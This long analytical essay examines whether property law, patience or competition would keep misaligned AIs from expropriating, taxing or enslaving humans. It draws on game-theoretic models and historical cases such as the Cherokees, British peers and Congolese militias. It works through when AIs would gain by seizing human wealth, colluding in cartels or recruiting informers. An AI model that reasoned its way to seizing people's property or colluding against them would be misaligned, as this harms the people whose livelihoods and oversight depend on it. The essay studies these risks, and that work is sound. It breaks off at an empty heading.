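If the law protects property perfectly, how well people live depends on how fast their property grows compared with everyone else's. Suppose humans own 90 units of wealth and AIs own 10, all assets return 20% a year, and the price of land rises at the same rate as total wealth. Humans spend half their return, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. AIs spend nothing, so theirs grows by 20%.

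| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share | Land that human wealth can buy (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 100 |
| 25 | 975 | 954 | 51% | 56 |
| 50 | 10,565 | 91,004 | 10% | 12 |
| 75 | 114,471 | 8,681,470 | 1% | 1 |

After 50 years, human wealth is 117 times larger, but total wealth is 1,016 times larger. People can buy 117 times as many manufactured goods at unchanged prices, but less than an eighth as much land. A woman who starts out spending $40,000 a year, half of it on food and housing whose prices rise in proportion to land prices, can spend $4.7 million a year by then, but the same food and housing cost $20 million a year.

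She avoids most of this if she owns her home and the land that feeds her, or if land prices rise less than 117-fold. Saving also helps a great deal. If humans spend only a tenth of their return, after 50 years they still hold 80% of all wealth and can buy 88% as much land as they could at the start. In Hanson's em economy, where wealth could double in a month, most people would struggle to spend even a tenth of their gains.

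Thrift won't protect humans' share of wealth if AIs are better investors. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, because they could hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If humans and AIs both spend nothing, but humans earn 15% a year and AIs earn 20%, the human share of wealth falls from 90% to 52% in 50 years. Assuming that AIs spend nothing is harsher than necessary, since an AI that wants paperclips must eventually stop investing and make some, though a patient one could wait a very long time.

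### Why strong groups rarely rob small ones

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answers the many readers who thought robots would exterminate people with an example from an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could band together and kill everyone tall, but they don't, because the next massacre might be of blond people and because some of their best friends are tall. He adds that conspiracies are hard to organize, so the victims must own enough to be worth the effort. Victims who are well integrated into society hear of the plan early and can strike back or suggest another target.

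A simple calculation shows when the fear of losing their own property next would deter AIs from seizing human property. Suppose several equally rich AIs own everything that people don't, and could seize the human share of all wealth, h, and divide it equally. Each AI would then face an added chance, p, that a later coalition takes everything it has. Each can expect an equal part of 1 − p if they seize the human share, compared with an equal part of 1 − h if they leave it alone, so seizure pays whenever h is greater than p. If people own 90% of all wealth, even an 80% risk won't deter the AIs, but if people own 10%, a 15% risk will. Seizure therefore becomes less attractive as AI wealth grows and the human share shrinks. The most dangerous time may be early on, if some AIs become strong enough to take human property before they have much of their own to lose.

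The calculation leaves out the damage that a seizure does to production. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, bases his argument for letting AIs own property largely on this damage. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would then trust that property was safe. His evidence is Russia after the revolution, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks attacked almost everyone's property at once. The collapse shows how much an economy needs property rights of some kind, but it is weak evidence about how much damage would come from robbing a single group that produces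 nothing.

That cost depends on what the robbery leads others to expect. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* distinguishes supports for law that would work among any agents from those that may be unique to humans. Plotters of any kind risk punishment while they recruit, and any successful plot makes the next one easier to organize. Compassion and conformity also keep people from looting the weak, but AIs may lack both. The essay also warns that three agents who together outweigh everyone else can conspire far more easily than millions can. It adds that an obvious dividing line makes a seizure safer for the robbers, because everyone can guess which side the others will take and because the robbery looks like a special case that nobody will repeat. A clear line between AIs and humans therefore makes p small in the calculation.

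### Half a percent per generation

In his review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan reasons that because ems live through millennia in one human year, a 0.5% chance per em generation that they expropriate humanity comes to about 40% per human year. These figures imply roughly 100 em generations per human year.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is much weaker than telling people not to worry. He also said that he could predict little beyond the year or two that the age of em would last. Caplan objected that this did not address the arithmetic, and that humans were likely to be wiped out within a year.

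His figures don't quite support that, since at a 40% risk each year, disaster becomes more likely than not only in the second year. They also depend on what counts as a generation. If ems live a thousand years for each of ours and a generation is 25 years, the risk is 18% a year. If a generation is a century-long career, the risk is 5%. Even at 5%, people would have only about an 8% chance of keeping their property for 50 years.

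A better reply to Caplan is that the risks in different generations may not be independent. If the 0.5% reflects doubt about whether em law is stable at all, each peaceful generation is evidence that the next will be peaceful too. But if it reflects recurring wars and revolutions, which Hanson names as the main long-run danger to humans, the risks do add up.

Caplan isn't personally worried, because he expects employers to copy only docile workers. His reasoning depends on the ems' values, which Hanson had hoped to make less important.

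Large numbers of agents raise the same problem as speed. In *48*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that once one had done so, others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one seizes property is 63%. His guest, Assadi, found this somewhat concerning but thought the AIs might police one another to protect the system.

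### A law for AIs only

AIs might also have property law that works well among themselves but doesn't protect people. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans to hens. People who see a farmer collect eggs in his own barn don't think he is a thief or refuse to trade with him, and AIs could likewise take from humans and still trust each other. AIs might build that trust by inspecting each other's minds, or by jointly building a third AI to enforce their deals, and people would lack the skill to check either one. The same page imagines a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. We could predict that humans would end up running the city, even without knowing how or when.

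American slavery is a more troubling comparison, because those excluded were people. For generations, the law denied enslaved people any property, including their own labour, while it protected the property of free white citizens well. Robbing one group did not make the robbers' own property unsafe, because nearly everyone on the stronger side accepted a clear line around who could be robbed.

Unlike hens, people would enter this future owning property. The same registers would record their property and the AIs', and the two could become hard to separate. Suppose AIs own 60% of a power company and people own 40%, and some AIs have lent money to the human shareholders against their shares. Cancelling the human shares would change who controls the company and leave the lenders with bad debts. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson wants to build on such ties by enforcing retirement and inheritance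 contracts so consistently that later generations would fear to break them. He also wants people to put less emphasis on the difference between "them" and "us".

Filan points out that AIs could instead respect the property only of those who still do useful work. Assadi replies with an example of three grades of AI, of which A is the weakest. If B and C help to rob humans who are no longer useful, A will see that it could be next, since better models will one day make it useless too. This argument works only if progress continues and an old AI can't move its goals and savings into a newer model. Assadi says that if AIs can keep upgrading themselves, perhaps humans can too. But upgrading an AI is probably much easier, because engineers can read and change every number in it, which they can't do with a brain.

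Losses can also be legal, since a law that binds everyone equally can still favor the majority who write it. A commenter under Hanson's post imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal, and notes that hyperinflation would wipe out old fortunes.

### What protects retirees

In most rich countries, retirees have three protections besides the general usefulness of property law. They vote, they have children and grandchildren who care what happens to them, and nearly every younger person expects to be old one day and so has a selfish reason to keep old age safe. Family ties have mattered even under a murderous government. When the Nazis began to kill disabled people, some of the strongest resistance came from their families.

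Hanson thinks people give feelings too much credit for protecting property. *Retiring Humans* describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people, many of whom believed that only empathy keeps the young from killing them for their money. He thinks the economic reasons for respecting property are real but hard to see. The example of retirees can't settle whether law or affection protects them, because they benefit from both. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests looking at people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. The essay's guess, made without an extensive search for evidence, is that most of them fare better than they would without law.

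Courts carry out the wishes of the dead, who can no longer vote, fight or work. The living have reasons to want this, since heirs gain from it and anyone who writes a will hopes that others will honour it. An AI that planned to leave its property to a successor might want the same courts to stay reliable. But it would have no human grandparents and would never expect to become a human pensioner. Of the retirees' three protections, people among misaligned AIs would at first keep their votes, for as long as elections still decided anything. They would also keep whatever sympathy obsolete AIs thought it prudent to show.

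### The British aristocracy after the factories came

A better comparison may be the feudal aristocracy, a propertied class that lived through an Industrial Revolution made by others. Beren (2024) uses its fate as a guide to intuition in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He doubts that people would remain comfortable owners in a competitive AI economy, even if they began with all the capital and the change was peaceful.

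British aristocrats kept more of their wealth than he implies. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* examines the estates that peers left between 1858 and 2018. Their average wealth peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century, fell to about £5 million after the Second World War, and recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. That still put the average peer in the richest 1% of the country. These figures omit wealth in family trusts, so the peers' actual wealth was greater.

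*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton 2024) finds that the decline began only after the First World War, more than a century after the first factories. It finds no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, and gives tax avoidance a larger role than earlier historians did. If peers moved their money out of reach of the inheritance tax, part of the recorded fall in their wealth was not a real loss.

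The peers' average wealth is still below its peak after a century in which the British economy grew several times over, whereas the humans in the dilution example got richer every year. The averages may also overstate how well the old families did, since successful businessmen kept receiving hereditary titles. Even so, the British peers were more fortunate than Russian nobles, who also shared a language, a religion and a legal system with their neighbours but lost their land within months of the revolution.

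### Treaties and Native American land

The United States made more than 350 treaties with Native American nations, which still lost most of their land. The Cherokees are the hardest case for Hanson, because they did much of what he recommends. By 1830, they had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government still forced about 16,000 of them west in 1838 and 1839, and by the usual estimate some 4,000 died.

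President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt farming methods that needed far less land, so that the government could acquire the rest without ruining them. Andrew Jackson broke the government's agreements with the tribes, out of racism and because the government couldn't keep settlers off their land. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars longer and costlier.

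This defence concedes that even the policy Assadi considers rational would have taken most of the tribes' land. In conversation with Filan, he guessed that farming would have let them manage on perhaps 10% of it, and he described the plan as a partly coerced sale. The broken treaties made other tribes fear that they would be next, but they didn't make white Americans doubt their own title to land. Settlers went on buying, mortgaging and inheriting the land that the government had taken.

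Much of the later loss happened through legislation. In 1887 Congress began to divide reservations into family plots and open the rest to settlers. Those openings, private sales and unpaid taxes reduced tribal land from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Korinek and Stiglitz's ban on selling reserved land would prevent most such losses, but only for as long as the legislature kept the ban in place.

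### What differed

| | British peers | Cherokees | People among misaligned AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Same courts and deeds as the factory owners | Treaties, while Georgia barred them from testifying against whites | The same law, at least at first |
| Kinship | Marriages with the newly rich | Some marriages with settlers | None |
| Votes | Seats in the House of Lords | None | All of them at first |
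| Land | Little use to factories, apart from coal and building sites | Good for cotton, with gold in the hills | Depends on how much land and energy AIs want |

The peers and the Cherokees differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most, but the minerals under their land provide a little evidence. Industrialists paid royalties for the coal under some peers' estates, while settlers who wanted the gold under Cherokee land came and dug it up. Valuable land made the peers richer and the Cherokees poorer, which suggests that demand for land is dangerous mainly to owners whose titles the stronger side doesn't have to respect.

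Assadi would discount the Cherokee case because Jackson's racism is a poor guide to an AI that only wants paperclips. That seems fair, but the affection that protects retirees and the marriages that joined dukes to bankers' daughters are poor guides to such an AI as well. Without hatred or affection, whether people keep their property depends on how the cost of enforcing their titles compares with the value of what they own. Hanson's ems would have little reason to take people's land, because they live in compact cities and hardly want the rest of the Earth. AIs that wanted it for solar panels would be in the position of the settlers in Georgia, and legal title alone would not protect people from them. The Cherokees won in the Supreme Court, but the ruling did them little good because nobody with soldiers would enforce it.

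## Why a stronger AI might leave people something

Even an AI with no respect for legal titles might hold back for selfish reasons. Thompson models this as four games between people who own zinc and a misaligned AI that wants it. In the first game, a government can punish the AI. In the other three, the AI is too strong to punish, and what it leaves people depends on what it would lose by taking more.

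### A thief that governments can punish

The AI moves first and either buys zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, people can let the theft go, or they can recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Suppose the AI gains 100 if it steals and goes unpunished, gains 40 if it buys, and loses 50 if it steals and is punished. People lose 30 if they let the theft go and 20 if they punish it, so they would punish it. The AI expects this, so it buys the zinc and gains 40 instead of stealing it and losing 50.

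If punishing cost 35, people would let the theft go, so the AI would steal. Thompson compares this to the petty crime that societies tolerate because catching every offender would cost too much. But if punishing costs 20, an AI can exploit this tolerance by taking 15 at a time, as often as it likes, and people will never find it worthwhile to respond. A government could deter this by punishing small thefts at a loss to build a reputation for toughness, but that isn't possible in a game with only one round.

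### Leaving for another ruler

In the second game, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move part of their zinc production from one territory to another. Each year, the local AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or "skim" by taking only some of it. If it ever steals everything, people leave for good. The AI never buys, because skimming always leaves it better off.

Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything once, T its yearly gain from skimming, and s its yearly gain after people have left. With a discount factor of δ, skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the AI does at least as well by skimming when

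T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which rearranges to δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the threshold for δ is 60/90, or about 0.667. An AI with δ = 0.9 values skimming at 400 and stealing at 190, so it skims. An AI with δ = 0.5 values skimming at 80 and stealing at 110, so it takes everything.

Thompson likens this to economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory that households move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best, which makes towns compete for residents. The comparison works better for skills and savings than for zinc, because a family can't take a mine with it to another town.

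Thompson also assumes that the neighbouring AI would leave the newcomers something, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. People gain nothing by moving if the neighbour is as greedy and impatient as the AI they left, or if the AIs agree not to compete for them.

### Bandits who settle down

In the third game, one AI dominates, and people can't leave or make any other move. The AI can still choose between taking everything and taking part of it each year, which Thompson now calls taxing. The threshold for δ is the same as before, but s is now low because people who have lost everything once have little reason to produce more than they need.

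The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why most people under the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang seemed to prefer him to roving bandits. Feng taxed them heavily year after year, while the bandits robbed them and left. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so people stop producing what he might steal. A bandit who settles down gets more by leaving his victims a reason to work and by keeping other thieves away, as Feng's army did.

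How much such a ruler leaves depends on how people respond to taxes. Suppose a village makes 100 units when untaxed and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. To collect the most revenue, the ruler sets the tax at 50%. The village then makes 50 units, and he takes 25. At 60%, he would get only 24. Since he collects half of any increase in output, he will build a road that costs 10 only if it adds at least 20. He wouldn't build one that added 15, even though it would be worth more than it cost.

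Olson compared this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that hunts elk. But ranchers also send cattle to slaughter once they are worth more as beef, so they face the same choice between T and S.

Some evidence suggests that armed groups behave this way. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied 650 locations in eastern Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. In 2000, the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and protected the miners. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived, because miners could easily hide gold but not what they bought with it.

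Households did better under a settled group from a popular militia or the Congolese army, judging by measures such as the assets they owned and how many people married. They did no better under groups from outside. This counts against a hopeful reading of Thompson's third game, because a misaligned AI would have even weaker ties to the population than a foreign militia. It would probably also be much better at finding hidden gold.

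In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as close to a profit-maximizer, which doesn't describe rulers like Stalin and Mao. An AI that wanted only zinc might fit Olson's assumption better, but one whose goal involved reshaping or controlling people might, like Stalin and Mao, give up a great deal of output for it.

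### How long an AI would wait

Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be very patient because, unlike people, it can survive through backups, so most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against an AI safety proposal to build AIs that care only about the short term, on the theory that they would have less reason to seek power. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to preserve the people it lived off. The proposal is meant to keep AIs from becoming that powerful in the first place, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows that a failure would be very bad for people.

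A long life isn't enough to make an AI patient, though, because it could invest what it seized. If it could earn 50% a year, a dollar next year would be worth 67 cents today, and the AI in the example would be at the threshold however long it expected to live. In Hanson's growth example, the machine economy grows by 45% a year. An AI that earned that much would value a dollar next year at 69 cents, just enough for it to hold back. In his em economy, which doubles every month, a dollar next year would be worth about a fortieth of a cent. People would be safe there only if the taxes they paid grew about as fast as the economy.

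Rivals also shorten an AI's time horizon. Suppose they have a 30% chance of displacing it each year. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 then values next year's taxes at 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of their face value, slightly below the threshold, so it takes everything now. If the yearly chance of displacement is above one third, even an AI that values the future as much as the present would take everything now.

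This undermines the second game, where people can leave only if there are rivals to go to. Competition for people should also reduce what an AI can skim, which makes seizing everything more tempting. If T falls from 40 to 20, the threshold rises to 0.889, and an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 will hold back only if its yearly chance of displacement is below about 6%.

*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tested Olson's claim about time horizons with the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group. By 2009, the group governed most villages in one chiefdom in eastern Congo, where it ran courts and collected about $500 a year in poll taxes from each village but rarely raided them. That year, some 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove the group into a nearby forest without destroying it. It could no longer tax the villages, so it raided them instead. As a former fighter told the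 researchers, "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it." The group's pillaging rose by 350% in those villages and didn't change elsewhere.

The comparison rests on 18 villages in a single chiefdom, where raids had been so rare that a large percentage increase could mean fairly few attacks. Life under the FDLR also hadn't been especially safe, and residents considered their protection effective in only 22% of its villages, compared with 38% elsewhere. But the researchers found little support for other explanations, such as retaliation or fighting with the army. Similarly, if a government weakened an AI's hold on a territory without disarming it, the AI might switch from taxing the people there to raiding them.

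An AI could try to reassure people by limiting its own powers. Thompson suggests it might fix its tax rate or promise a hearing before it took anything, because people who felt secure would produce more. Olson explains that such promises are hard to believe because no court can enforce them against an absolute ruler, and everyone knows he may later gain by breaking them. Economists call this a commitment problem. Olson thought hereditary monarchy eased the problem a little, because a king who cared about his heirs had a reason to look after what they would inherit.

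### When the AI doesn't need people

An AI's patience protects people only if the AI would lose something without them. The examples so far assume an AI that takes everything gets very little afterwards, because people have left or stopped producing. If machines can work the same mines, the amount it gets afterwards, s, is much higher.

| What changes | S | T | s | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
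| Original example | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.667 |
| People own twice as much that the AI can seize | 200 | 40 | 10 | 0.842 |
| Machines replace most of the lost output | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.857 |
| Machines are worth as much to the AI as taxes | 100 | 40 | 40 | 1 |

In the last row, the AI would need a discount factor of 1, which is impossible for an agent that prefers to have goods sooner. If s is higher, even a discount factor of 1 wouldn't be enough. A patient AI would then be more dangerous than an impatient one only in that it would keep the land longer.

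Thompson expects people to remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage. But the AI also has to compare taxing people with using their land for something else. In the earlier example, one person's land could power four machines, and the AI would probably get more from the machines than from taxing her, however heavily.

Such an AI might not bother to rob people, but it could still ruin them by polluting their water or building over their farms. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, following the economist Ronald Coase's argument that two sides can bargain over harm if making and enforcing a deal is cheap enough. People would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. However, the kind of AI most likely to harm people out of indifference is one that doesn't need anything they own or make, and it won't accept payment.

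### Payment in advance

Thompson's fourth game looks even worse for people, because the AI can take from them only once and has no future taxes to protect. This time, people move first, and they can produce a large surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. The AI steals any surplus. If there is none, it has almost nothing to steal, and it can either ignore people or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later.

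Suppose buying zinc from people is worth 50 to the AI, its next best use of the time is worth 40, and robbing people who have almost nothing is worth 5. The AI will pay in advance if its discount factor over the wait for delivery is at least 40/50, or 0.8. People then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. That threat requires the AI to be able to come back, so the encounter isn't quite a single meeting. If there were a 25% chance that another AI would seize the zinc first, the purchase would be worth at most 37.5, which is less than 40, so the AI wouldn't pay however patient it was.

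Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from one game to the next. Yet people who sell on credit in the fourth game receive their best possible payoff, the same one they get when a government protects them. In the third game, they lose something every year to the AI that taxes them. They do better in the fourth because Thompson now lets them refuse to produce, so the AI can get a large amount of zinc only by buying it.

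He also assumes that the AI pays as good a price as it would in an ordinary market, but nothing in the game guarantees this. If people have no other buyer, the AI could offer them barely more than subsistence, and they would still be better off accepting. At that price, most of the advantage over being taxed disappears.

The game is based on a real arrangement. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) describes how traders in late nineteenth-century west central Africa bought ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages in the interior. The traders travelled in caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, and controlled the supply of guns. The villagers were weaker and couldn't easily move, so they protected themselves by keeping little worth stealing. They didn't collect ivory or rubber until a trader had paid, usually in goods like tobacco and alcohol that people used up before anyone could take them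 back, and some traders waited years for delivery.

Credit also gave the traders a reason to protect the villagers, since a dead debtor couldn't repay. Some villages had wealth they couldn't hide, such as livestock, and charged visiting traders a fee that helped cover losses from raids. For example, if four caravans in five were peaceful and a raid cost a village 20, a fee of 5 from each peaceful caravan would make up the loss. A peaceful caravan would pay only if trading was worth more to it than robbery even after the fee. People could charge AIs a similar fee if enough of the AIs preferred to trade.

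Leeson's evidence comes from the accounts of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders, so the villagers' perspective is mostly missing. He acknowledges that a caravan without competitors could have paid villagers little more than they needed to survive, though one traveller complained that villagers already had so much cloth that he couldn't afford their prices.

People in a modern economy would find it harder to protect themselves as the villagers did. The villagers could leave rubber in the forest, but refusing to work today would protect only what people have yet to produce. An AI could still seize the houses, factories, power stations and land they already own.

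### If an AI can force people to work

People can't refuse to work for an AI that can force them to. Suppose the AI gains 50 by buying zinc worth 90 on credit for 40. Forced workers might produce zinc worth only 70 and cost 10 to keep alive, leaving 60 before the cost of guarding them. Force is then more profitable than credit if guarding costs less than 10. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to support their guards. Cheap cameras and software could make guarding much less expensive for an AI.

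The region Leeson studied had a long history of forced labour and the slave trade. Leeson finds few references to credit from the villages before about 1850, when slaves were still a major export, and many afterwards. Villagers could leave rubber unharvested in the forest, but they could still be seized themselves. Even after the slave trade declined, people could be taken captive over a debt. For example, when one chief couldn't repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats.

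Elsewhere in Africa, plentiful land helped make slavery common. *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009), a history of precolonial West Africa, explains that abundant land discouraged people from hiring free workers, and that the market for slaves was larger than the market for any other input to production. Someone who can farm for herself has little reason to work for a low wage, so an employer who wants her labour has more to gain from using force. The ability to leave helps people in Thompson's second game, but it can also give a ruler a reason to stop them from leaving.

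Whatley and Gillezeau estimate that 10.1 million people were taken from the coasts of West and West Central Africa between 1701 and 1850, from a region with about 28 million inhabitants in 1700. That is about 2 million people per 30-year lifetime, or 7% of the 1700 population. They give 9.3%, apparently by using the total for the whole transatlantic trade. Neither percentage includes the people killed in raids.

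Thompson treats enslavement as a version of his third game, in which the AI becomes a rational slave-owner. He argues that the AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough, and that its self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. Slave-owners in the United States had a reason to keep enslaved people alive. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, and the enslaved population still grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mostly through births.

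But that growth is compatible with terrible lives. Slave owners whipped people to make them work harder and sold children away from their parents. This cruelty was often profitable, so the owners' self-interest did not prevent it. Several Southern states also banned teaching enslaved people to read, because literacy could help them escape or organize. An AI might likewise prefer to keep its workers ignorant, even if education would make them more productive.

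In the Caribbean sugar colonies, where planters could buy new captives from slave ships, deaths outnumbered births for generations. A planter who could cheaply replace an enslaved worker lost little by working him to death. An AI that could replace human workers with machines would likewise lose little if they died. Of the human cases, slavery shows most clearly that a stronger party can spare people and still leave them almost nothing they value.

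### An AI that can't control its successors

All of these arguments take an AI's strength as given. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans asks how an AI would become strong enough to rob people. It starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain any. Suppose ten people own 10 units each. Overpowering the weakest costs the AI 1 unit, and each stronger person costs 2 units more than the last. The AI stops after five people, because overpowering the sixth would cost 11 units to gain 10. It has taken 50 units, spent 25, and left the five strongest people alone. If overpowering each person cost less than 10 units, it would take everything.

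Gans then assumes that an AI can't make itself more powerful and must build another AI that specializes in gaining power. An AI that makes paperclips would face the same danger as people who build an AI. The specialist would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take everything its maker owned. The paperclip AI would expect this and not build the specialist. It would still build AIs that do research, since they would lack the power to rob it, and those AIs wouldn't build a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason.

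The paperclip AI might try to design a specialist that hands over whatever it seizes and then switches itself off. Gans doubts this would work. The specialist could never be certain that its job was finished, so it might keep running and gathering power in case its maker needed more.

The result depends on the assumption that AIs can't improve themselves. As Gans acknowledges, an AI that could become more powerful while keeping its goals wouldn't need a specialist, and people would be in danger again. The result also depends on how sure the AI is that it would lose control of a specialist. Suppose it makes 10 paperclips now, would make 1,000 with an obedient specialist, and would make none with a disobedient one. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it will build the specialist whenever the chance of obedience is above 1%. Companies already take a similar risk by building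 more capable AIs without knowing how to control them reliably, which suggests an AI might too.

Gans concludes that if AIs restrain themselves, they can get resources only through voluntary trade, so they can't make people worse off. This is too strong, because the tenant farmer in the earlier example lost her plot through voluntary trade, when an AI offered her landlord more rent. The argument is also about a single AI. If there are several, one that refuses to build a stronger successor can still lose everything to a rival that took the risk and succeeded.

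## Whether many AIs would compete or act together

Fleeing one AI helps people only if another will treat them better, and a law that AIs keep among themselves protects people only if the AIs don't combine to exclude them. Both protections depend on AIs behaving as rivals. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a general case for having many AIs rather than one. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes over, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a great many AIs, about a tenth of them will advocate for people, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main danger of having many AIs is a long war among them with people as civilian casualties, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still tentatively prefer it.

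Their argument requires each AI's chance of sharing human values to be independent of the others'. If that chance is 10% and ten developers each build a different AI, the chance that at least one shares human values is 65%. If one developer runs a million copies of a single model, the chance is still about 10%, because the copies probably either all share human values or all lack them. The argument also requires the other AIs to be divided, since a united majority could ignore the ones that share human values.

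### When sellers can keep prices high

Economists have studied a similar question about firms, which can either undercut one another or collude to keep prices high. Suppose two AI agents repair water pumps in a town where 100 households each need one repair a month. A repair costs an agent $10, and a household will pay up to $20. If the agents compete, the price falls to about $10 and neither makes a profit. If both charge $20, each gets half the customers and makes a profit of $500 a month. Either could charge $19.99, take all the customers and make almost $1,000 that month. But if the other charges $10 from the next month on, neither will make a profit again.

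Keeping the price high is worth 500/(1 − δ) to each agent, and undercutting is worth about 1,000, so the high price can last if δ is at least 0.5. With n sellers, each gets only 1/n of the customers, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Five sellers need a discount factor of 0.8, and ten need 0.9.

The relevant δ covers the time it takes the other sellers to notice a price cut and respond. An agent that values next year at 0.9 of this year values next month at about 0.991 of this month. At most ten such agents can keep the price up if sellers can respond only once a year, and at most 114 if they can respond within a month. Hidden discounts make it harder to keep the price up, because a seller that nobody catches can go on undercutting. The sellers also need to keep meeting, without all knowing which month is the last. If they do know, none has a reason to hold back from undercutting in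 that month, so none has a reason to hold back in the month before, and so on back to the start.

Software can check and change prices within minutes, so AIs could sustain much larger cartels than people can. They may not need cartels, though, because AI agents could also make big firms cheaper to run. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which these lower costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms that operate across many industries.

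Patience might stop a dominant AI from taking everything people own, but it also makes collusion easier. With a discount factor of 0.9, two of the AIs in Thompson's second game would be patient enough to stop competing for residents. This only shows that a cartel can last. Charging $10 every month is also an equilibrium, and sellers who can't talk to each other may well settle on that price.

### Copies, readable code and a common interest

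Copies of one model might cooperate even if they met only once. Suppose the two repair agents choose between charging $20 and $18 for a single month. They earn $500 each if both charge $20 and $400 each if both charge $18. If they choose differently, the one charging $18 earns $800 and the other earns nothing. Charging $18 pays more whatever the other does. But an agent may take its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. If it thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 500q from charging $20 and 400q + 800(1 − q) from charging $18. It would then charge $20 if q is above 8/9, or about 89%.

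Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Two copies that reject the reasoning will both charge $18. Copies are likely to act alike because they think alike, but they won't necessarily cooperate.

Hadfield and Koh discuss research showing that if AIs can read each other's source code, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when they meet only once. Each repair agent could run a program that charges $20 if the other agent's program is identical and $18 if it isn't. Neither gains by switching to another program, because the other agent would then charge $18. This works for short programs, but nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to predict what it will do. An agent would also have to verify that the code it was shown is the code the other agent is running.

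Firms could end up with colluding agents without asking for them. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells pricing agents to competing firms and the agents happen to be good at keeping prices high together. The firms would earn more, so they would pay more for the agents.

AIs may all gain from taking what people own, but they still might not act together. Each AI might prefer to let the others fight and then collect a share, and they would also have to agree on the shares. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, language models cooperated in a repeated game where both sides gained from restraint. The models did worse in a game where both sides gained from agreeing but each gained more from a different agreement.

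### What an informer could gain

Suppose ten AIs plan to take 90 units of wealth from people and divide it equally, so that each gets 9. People could offer 20 to the first AI that reports the plan. They would then lose 20 instead of 90, and the informer would get 20 instead of 9. People have an advantage here because they need to win over only one of the AIs.

Competition authorities use the same idea when they spare the first cartel member to confess. In 1999, the French company Rhône-Poulenc escaped prosecution in the United States by exposing a worldwide vitamin cartel, and its Swiss partner Hoffmann-La Roche paid a $500 million fine. But by then the cartel had been raising prices for most of a decade.

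An AI would inform only if it believed that people could stop the plot, would reward it afterwards, and could protect it from the other nine. The reward would also have to serve its goal. If all ten AIs want as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who makes them, none will inform, because informing would leave 20 units of material for paperclips instead of 90. If one AI wants staples instead, it would get 20 units for staples by informing and 9 from the plot. AIs with different goals are therefore easier to turn against each other than AIs with the same goal. Different developers are more likely to produce AIs with different goals, but they may not.

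Copies of one model can also have different goals in practice. If two firms each tell their copy to maximize that firm's profit, the copies are rivals as long as they follow those instructions.

### Pricing experiments

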